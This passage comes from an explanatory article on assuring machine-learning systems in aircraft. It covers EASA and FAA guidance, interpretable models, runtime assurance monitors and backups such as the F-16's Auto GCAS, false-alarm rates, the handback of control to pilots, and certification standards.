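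The November 2025 proposal turns this work into draft standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that in September EASA still had to respond to them, so the proposal was not yet binding. The June 2026 concept paper, also non-binding, adds symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. It envisages some operations with no human user present, where nobody would receive explanations during the flight and the records for investigators would matter more.

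The FAA has published less detail on explanations. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles, such as introducing AI gradually and treating systems that keep learning in service differently from those that do not. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person. Both agencies already require cockpit equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way. Boeing did not assess MCAS under this requirement. A learned function has to meet it however good its explanations are, which is difficult if the function has modes that nobody has listed.

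### Models simple enough to read

Some researchers would rather use a model that people can understand than explain one they cannot. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. She also argued that simple models often perform as well as opaque ones when the data consist of a few meaningful quantities.

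A common objection to simple models is that they perform worse on complex tasks such as vision. Delseny and colleagues also point out that decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of questions, are unstable and cannot handle missing data. Because of this instability, retraining a tree on slightly different data could change behaviour that pilots had learned to expect.

The optimised ACAS X table had a much lower collision risk than the readable TCAS rules, which seems to support the reply. But TCAS was never simple, and engineers did not derive its rules by optimisation. A short set of rules fitted to the ACAS X table might come closer to the table's performance than TCAS does. Developers could measure the remaining difference before deciding that they need a neural network.

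People can miss a model's errors even when the model is readable. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

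Designers can also divide the task, for example by using a neural network to find other aircraft in camera images and a table or a short set of rules to choose the manoeuvre. Pilots could then learn how the aircraft responds to traffic, even if nobody could explain how the network recognised it. They would still need protection against the network's errors, because the rules would also steer around an aircraft that the network had falsely detected.

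## Making learned automation fail gradually

Graceful degradation means losing capability in steps that remain safe and understandable, instead of all at once. On Air France 447, the crew lost the autopilot, autothrust and stall protection within a few seconds. A more gradual design would put several steps between full automation and none.

| Step | Taxiing under a learned steering system | Cruising under a learned flight controller |
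|---|---|---|
| Full function | Normal speed | Follows the route and steers around weather |
| Reduced function | Slows down | Keeps its course and altitude and starts no new manoeuvres |
| Safe state | Stops | Holds pitch, bank and thrust |
| Handback with notice | Pilot takes over from a standstill | Pilot takes over from steady flight |

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the demonstration that the normal, slow and stopped taxi steps come from. The other entries are illustrations. An aircraft in cruise cannot stop, so it can stay in its safe state only until terrain, traffic or fuel becomes a problem.

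Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously, so the cockpit has to show each step clearly.

### A monitor and a backup

Engineers can build such steps with runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor watches a less trusted controller and switches to a simpler backup before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. It works in a loop that repeats many times a second:

1. The learned controller calculates a command, such as a turn.
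2. The monitor predicts whether the backup could still keep the aircraft safe if the aircraft carried out that command.
3. If it could, the command goes to the controls unchanged.
4. If it could not, the backup takes over and flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers have already verified.
5. Once the danger has passed, the learned controller resumes, either automatically or when a pilot allows it.

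*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the monitor does not depend on how the main controller works. Engineers therefore don't have to verify the monitor again when they retrain the network. But the paper also warns that engineers still need some confidence in the controller, even with a monitor.

The backup can be much less capable than the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The network may be better at finding an efficient route, but it can move the controls only while the monitor permits it. A fixed limit on the network's output, like the one on the redesigned MCAS, is simpler but does not account for how close the aircraft is to a hill.

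### Setting the boundary

The monitor has to act well before the aircraft reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time. The switching boundary therefore has to enclose only states from which the backup can still recover.

For an aircraft diving towards flat ground at constant speed, the height needed to recover is approximately:

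height = v × sin(d) × t + v² × (1 − cos(d)) ÷ (g × (n − 1))

Here v is the speed, d the dive angle, t the delay before the pull-up begins, g the acceleration due to gravity and n the load during the pull-up, as a multiple of the aircraft's weight. Suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees and 400 knots, or 675 feet per second. It takes 2.5 seconds to detect the danger and roll the wings level, and then pulls up at 5 g:

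844 feet during the delay + 474 feet during the pull-up = about 1,320 feet

The aircraft loses nearly two-thirds of the height before the pull-up starts, so a slow monitor adds significantly to the loss. An airliner limited to 2.5 g would need about 2,100 feet, even if it could roll as quickly as a fighter.

Engineers can calculate the boundary in advance or have the aircraft's computer simulate the backup manoeuvre continually during flight. Simulation works better for complicated aircraft and changing surroundings, but its errors grow the further ahead it predicts.

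### The F-16's ground collision system

Auto GCAS, the F-16 system that rolls the wings level and pulls up, is the best-tested example of runtime assurance, with the pilot as the less trusted controller. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

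Its designers ranked their requirements in an unexpected order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions.

- **Do no harm.** The system stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speeds or high angles of attack, and when equipment it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, it might otherwise roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.
- **Do not interfere.** It stays inactive during landings. Pilots can interrupt the manoeuvre, switch the system off, or choose smaller safety margins for low flying.
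- **Prevent collisions.** It compares the predicted recovery path with a digital map of the terrain and acts when the two would meet.

Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot in a study of its development said that pilots would probably switch it off after a single unnecessary pull-up, and they would then lose its protection.

In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they felt they had to, to find out which activations pilots would consider unnecessary. The designers then decided that an activation is not a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would work. The diving fighter in the example loses about 340 feet per second, so the system would have to act between roughly 1,320 and 1,820 feet. Any errors in the map, the measured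 height and the predicted path have to fit within those 500 feet.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of those crashes. Both organisations helped develop the system, and the count of rescues leaves out any crashes it failed to prevent. But the rescues are strong evidence that an automatic backup can work in service. F-35s began receiving the system in 2019, and more than 3,200 of them will eventually have it, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*.

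The problem suited this approach unusually well because the ground does not move and one manoeuvre is nearly always right. A related system for avoiding other aircraft has to evaluate nine manoeuvres. An airliner close to the ground is usually about to land, so the backup for a learned landing system would have to be a go-around, and the engines need time to produce the thrust for one.

### Tests with learned components

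Engineers have also put monitors on neural networks. In the taxi demonstration, a network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline using camera images, and the steering followed its estimate. The monitor used conventional programs to make separate estimates from GPS, inertial sensors and simple image processing. If the network seemed likely to steer the aircraft off the pavement, the monitor slowed or stopped the aircraft. Slowing down shortened the braking distance, which falls to about a quarter when the speed is halved. It also gave the network and the monitor time to improve their estimates, and made a hazardous stop on the runway less likely.

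The engineers trained some networks badly on purpose. They trained one only on morning images, then had it steer the aircraft at four in the afternoon, when the light was different. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

*Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), from DARPA, the US military's research agency, describes related tests on a real, small aircraft. When the camera view was noisy or obscured, the assurance software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. The software also steered the aircraft around obstacles it detected.

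Collision avoidance in flight has been harder. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) describes a network that learned to avoid traffic by trial and error and flew in a live demonstration in Washington State in 2021. It failed often enough that its developers concluded it needed a monitor. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a monitor for this kind of task. It predicts the aircraft's path under the network's plan and under a conventional planner's, then chooses between the two plans. The demonstrations included a deliberately defective network. In a separate formal analysis, engineers found that a collision avoidance network did not turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance.

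These demonstrations show that a monitor can catch faults its designers planted, but they give little evidence of how often it would miss a fault nobody had thought of.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A network produces an answer for any image, so a separate monitor has to detect when the answer is unreliable. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check. The examples here are for a network that finds the runway during a landing.

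| What the monitor checks | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Are the weather and distance within the design limits? | Errors under permitted conditions |
| Similarity to the training data | Does the image resemble the training images? | Errors on familiar-looking images |
| Signs of error in the network | Does the runway vanish from one image to the next? | Errors that stay consistent |

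To measure similarity, engineers can record the network's internal values for its training images and calculate how far a new image's values are from them. They can also train another network to compress and rebuild images. It usually rebuilds familiar images well, so a poor copy suggests the image is unfamiliar. But networks sometimes handle unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones, so Dario and colleagues regard unfamiliarity as only a rough guide to error.

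A network's own confidence is not enough to show that its output is reliable. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, note that a network can be highly confident and badly wrong about images unlike its training data. Their system, developed at Stanford University and Airbus, adapts a check that GPS receivers use to reject faulty satellite signals. A network locates known points on the runway, such as its corners, and the computer calculates where the aircraft must be to see them there. Four corners give eight measurements, two for each corner, but the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. The system uses the two extra measurements to check whether the corners match the runway's known shape, and rejects the estimate if they do not.

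This check catches a misplaced corner, but if the network found all four corners of an identical parallel runway, they would fit together and the check would accept them.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose that a learned system has one real fault per 10,000 flight hours. Its monitor detects 99 percent of faults and raises one false alarm per 100 hours. In 10,000 hours, it will raise on average 0.99 real alarms and 100 false ones:

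0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100) = about 1 percent

Only about one alarm in 100 is real. Detecting every fault would barely change this, because the false alarms come from the much longer periods when nothing is wrong. Cutting false alarms to one per 10,000 hours would make about half of all alarms real.

That target is hard for a camera monitor to meet. At ten images a second, it checks 36,000 images an hour. If it wrongly rejected one in 1,000 and raised an alarm each time, it would produce 36 false alarms an hour. Designers can make it wait until several images in a row look wrong, but the aircraft then gets closer to danger before the backup acts, so they must move the boundary further out.

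Responding to alarms gradually makes false ones less disruptive. If each alarm handed control straight to the pilots, they would take over needlessly about 100 times for every time they were needed. If the automation instead slowed down or postponed a manoeuvre while it checked another sensor, most of the false alarms would cause little trouble.

A monitor that misses 1 percent of these faults misses one per million hours, which is ten times the acceptable rate if a missed fault would be hazardous.

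### Weak points in the design

A monitor that shares sensors with the network may fail with it. Cofer's taxi system reduced this risk by using several sources, but it also used the image-processing estimate to correct the GPS position, and the inertial estimate could start from either. If the image processing used the same camera as the network, a misaligned camera could cause a common-cause failure, introducing errors into the network and eventually into every monitor.

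Cofer also asks whether engineers can make the monitor and backup simpler than the network they protect. If a simple program could find a runway as reliably as a neural network, nobody would need the network. Engineers may be able to solve this by giving the monitor an easier task. It can detect that the aircraft is about to leave the pavement without finding the exact centreline.

A simple backup may also be wrong for the situation. Holding altitude is usually safe in cruise, but dangerous if the engines cannot maintain speed. A network that adapts to damage might cope with more situations, but would be hard to trust as a backup. NASA tested such a network in flight with simulated faults between 2006 and 2008. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) lists unpredictable behaviour in unexpected fault conditions among the concerns that emerged, and an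 aircraft most needs its backup in those conditions.

Control can also switch rapidly between the network and the backup. The backup moves the aircraft just inside the boundary, the network takes control again and steers it back out, and the cycle repeats. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until the danger has clearly passed. Auto GCAS does this by continuing its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground.

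Another remedy is to mix the two sets of commands instead of switching between them. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested this in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Their system calculates:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ = e^(−βh)

The margin h is how far the aircraft would stay inside its limits if the backup took over now, and β controls how late the backup begins to act. As the aircraft approaches the limit, h falls to 0 and λ rises from near 0, where the pilot has control, to 1, where the backup has full control.

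Pilots tried to break through limits on altitude, position and g-load. The system completed all 14 test points and kept the aircraft inside the altitude and position limits. The g-load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the system's model of it. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as authority shifted between the pilot and the backup, so mixing had reduced the problem but not removed it. The model also left out airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. The system supervised a human pilot in these tests, so the results do not show how well the method would contain a neural network.

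Crews may be unprepared for a degraded state even if the automation handles it well. On XL Airways flight 888T, neither pilot trimmed by hand, although the display showed a message to do so. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would meet the real fault in the earlier example about once in 12 years, but a false alarm every six or seven weeks. Pilots would therefore mostly learn from everyday flying to ignore the alarm. They would need to practise each degraded state in a simulator, which is a good reason to have only a few.

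### Handing back control with notice

How much notice pilots get depends on what the monitor has detected. If a landing system cannot work in cloud and the weather report shows cloud at the destination, the crew may have half an hour. An unfamiliar image might give them seconds, and a sudden contradiction between sensors might give them none. When there is no notice, the backup should first put the aircraft in a safe state and, where possible, keep it there until the pilots are over the worst of the startle.

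The backup should hand over control only when a pilot deliberately takes it. Until then, it should keep flying and repeat its request for a pilot to take over. It should also leave the learned controller off until a pilot turns it back on, so that the crew always know who or what is flying. On Air France 447, by contrast, the guidance bars came back by themselves in a different mode.

Test aircraft often hand over control more abruptly. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a design in which a filter first corrects the network's commands. If the aircraft still breaks a safety limit, a monitor switches directly to the controls of a safety pilot, who watches throughout and is ready to take over at any time. In machine-learning dogfight tests on the X-62A, safety pilots could disengage the AI but never had to, according to the Air Force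 Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. An airline pilot several hours into a quiet flight would be much less ready to take over than these safety pilots.

### What a monitor counts for in certification

F3269, published by the standards organisation ASTM, is the main standard for runtime assurance. It covers unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to verify by ordinary means. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, a group that includes specialists from the FAA and Boeing, discuss the standard's second revision in *ASTM F3269*. Cofer wrote in 2020 that the standard's developers hoped the FAA would accept the monitors as sufficient, so that manufacturers could change the complex function without certifying the whole aircraft again.

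EASA's 2024 concept paper is stricter because it does not let the surrounding design lower a learned component's assurance level. That is reasonable while monitors are unproven, but it gives manufacturers less reason to invest in them. Regulators could resolve this by giving credit only for what a manufacturer has measured, such as the share of faults a monitor catches when tested on fault types not used to develop it.

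SAE and EUROCAE, two other standards bodies, have been drafting a process for machine learning called AS6983. As Cofer outlined in 2023, developers would have to test a network on inputs that fall between its training examples, on slightly altered inputs, and near the edge of its operating conditions. He suggested starting with functions whose failure would have minor effects, and with small networks that take a few numbers as input. Large networks that process camera images could not yet meet the requirements for critical functions.

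Taxiing may give regulators their first experience with a learned system that moves an airliner. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports that Boeing has demonstrated machine-learning taxi systems in a project with EASA to work out what the rules should require. According to Boeing (2025), a Cessna Caravan taxied at a NASA site that year with its pilots largely hands-off. The company expects pilots to monitor the system constantly. Bainbridge doubted that people could do this for more than half an hour, though most taxi runs are shorter.
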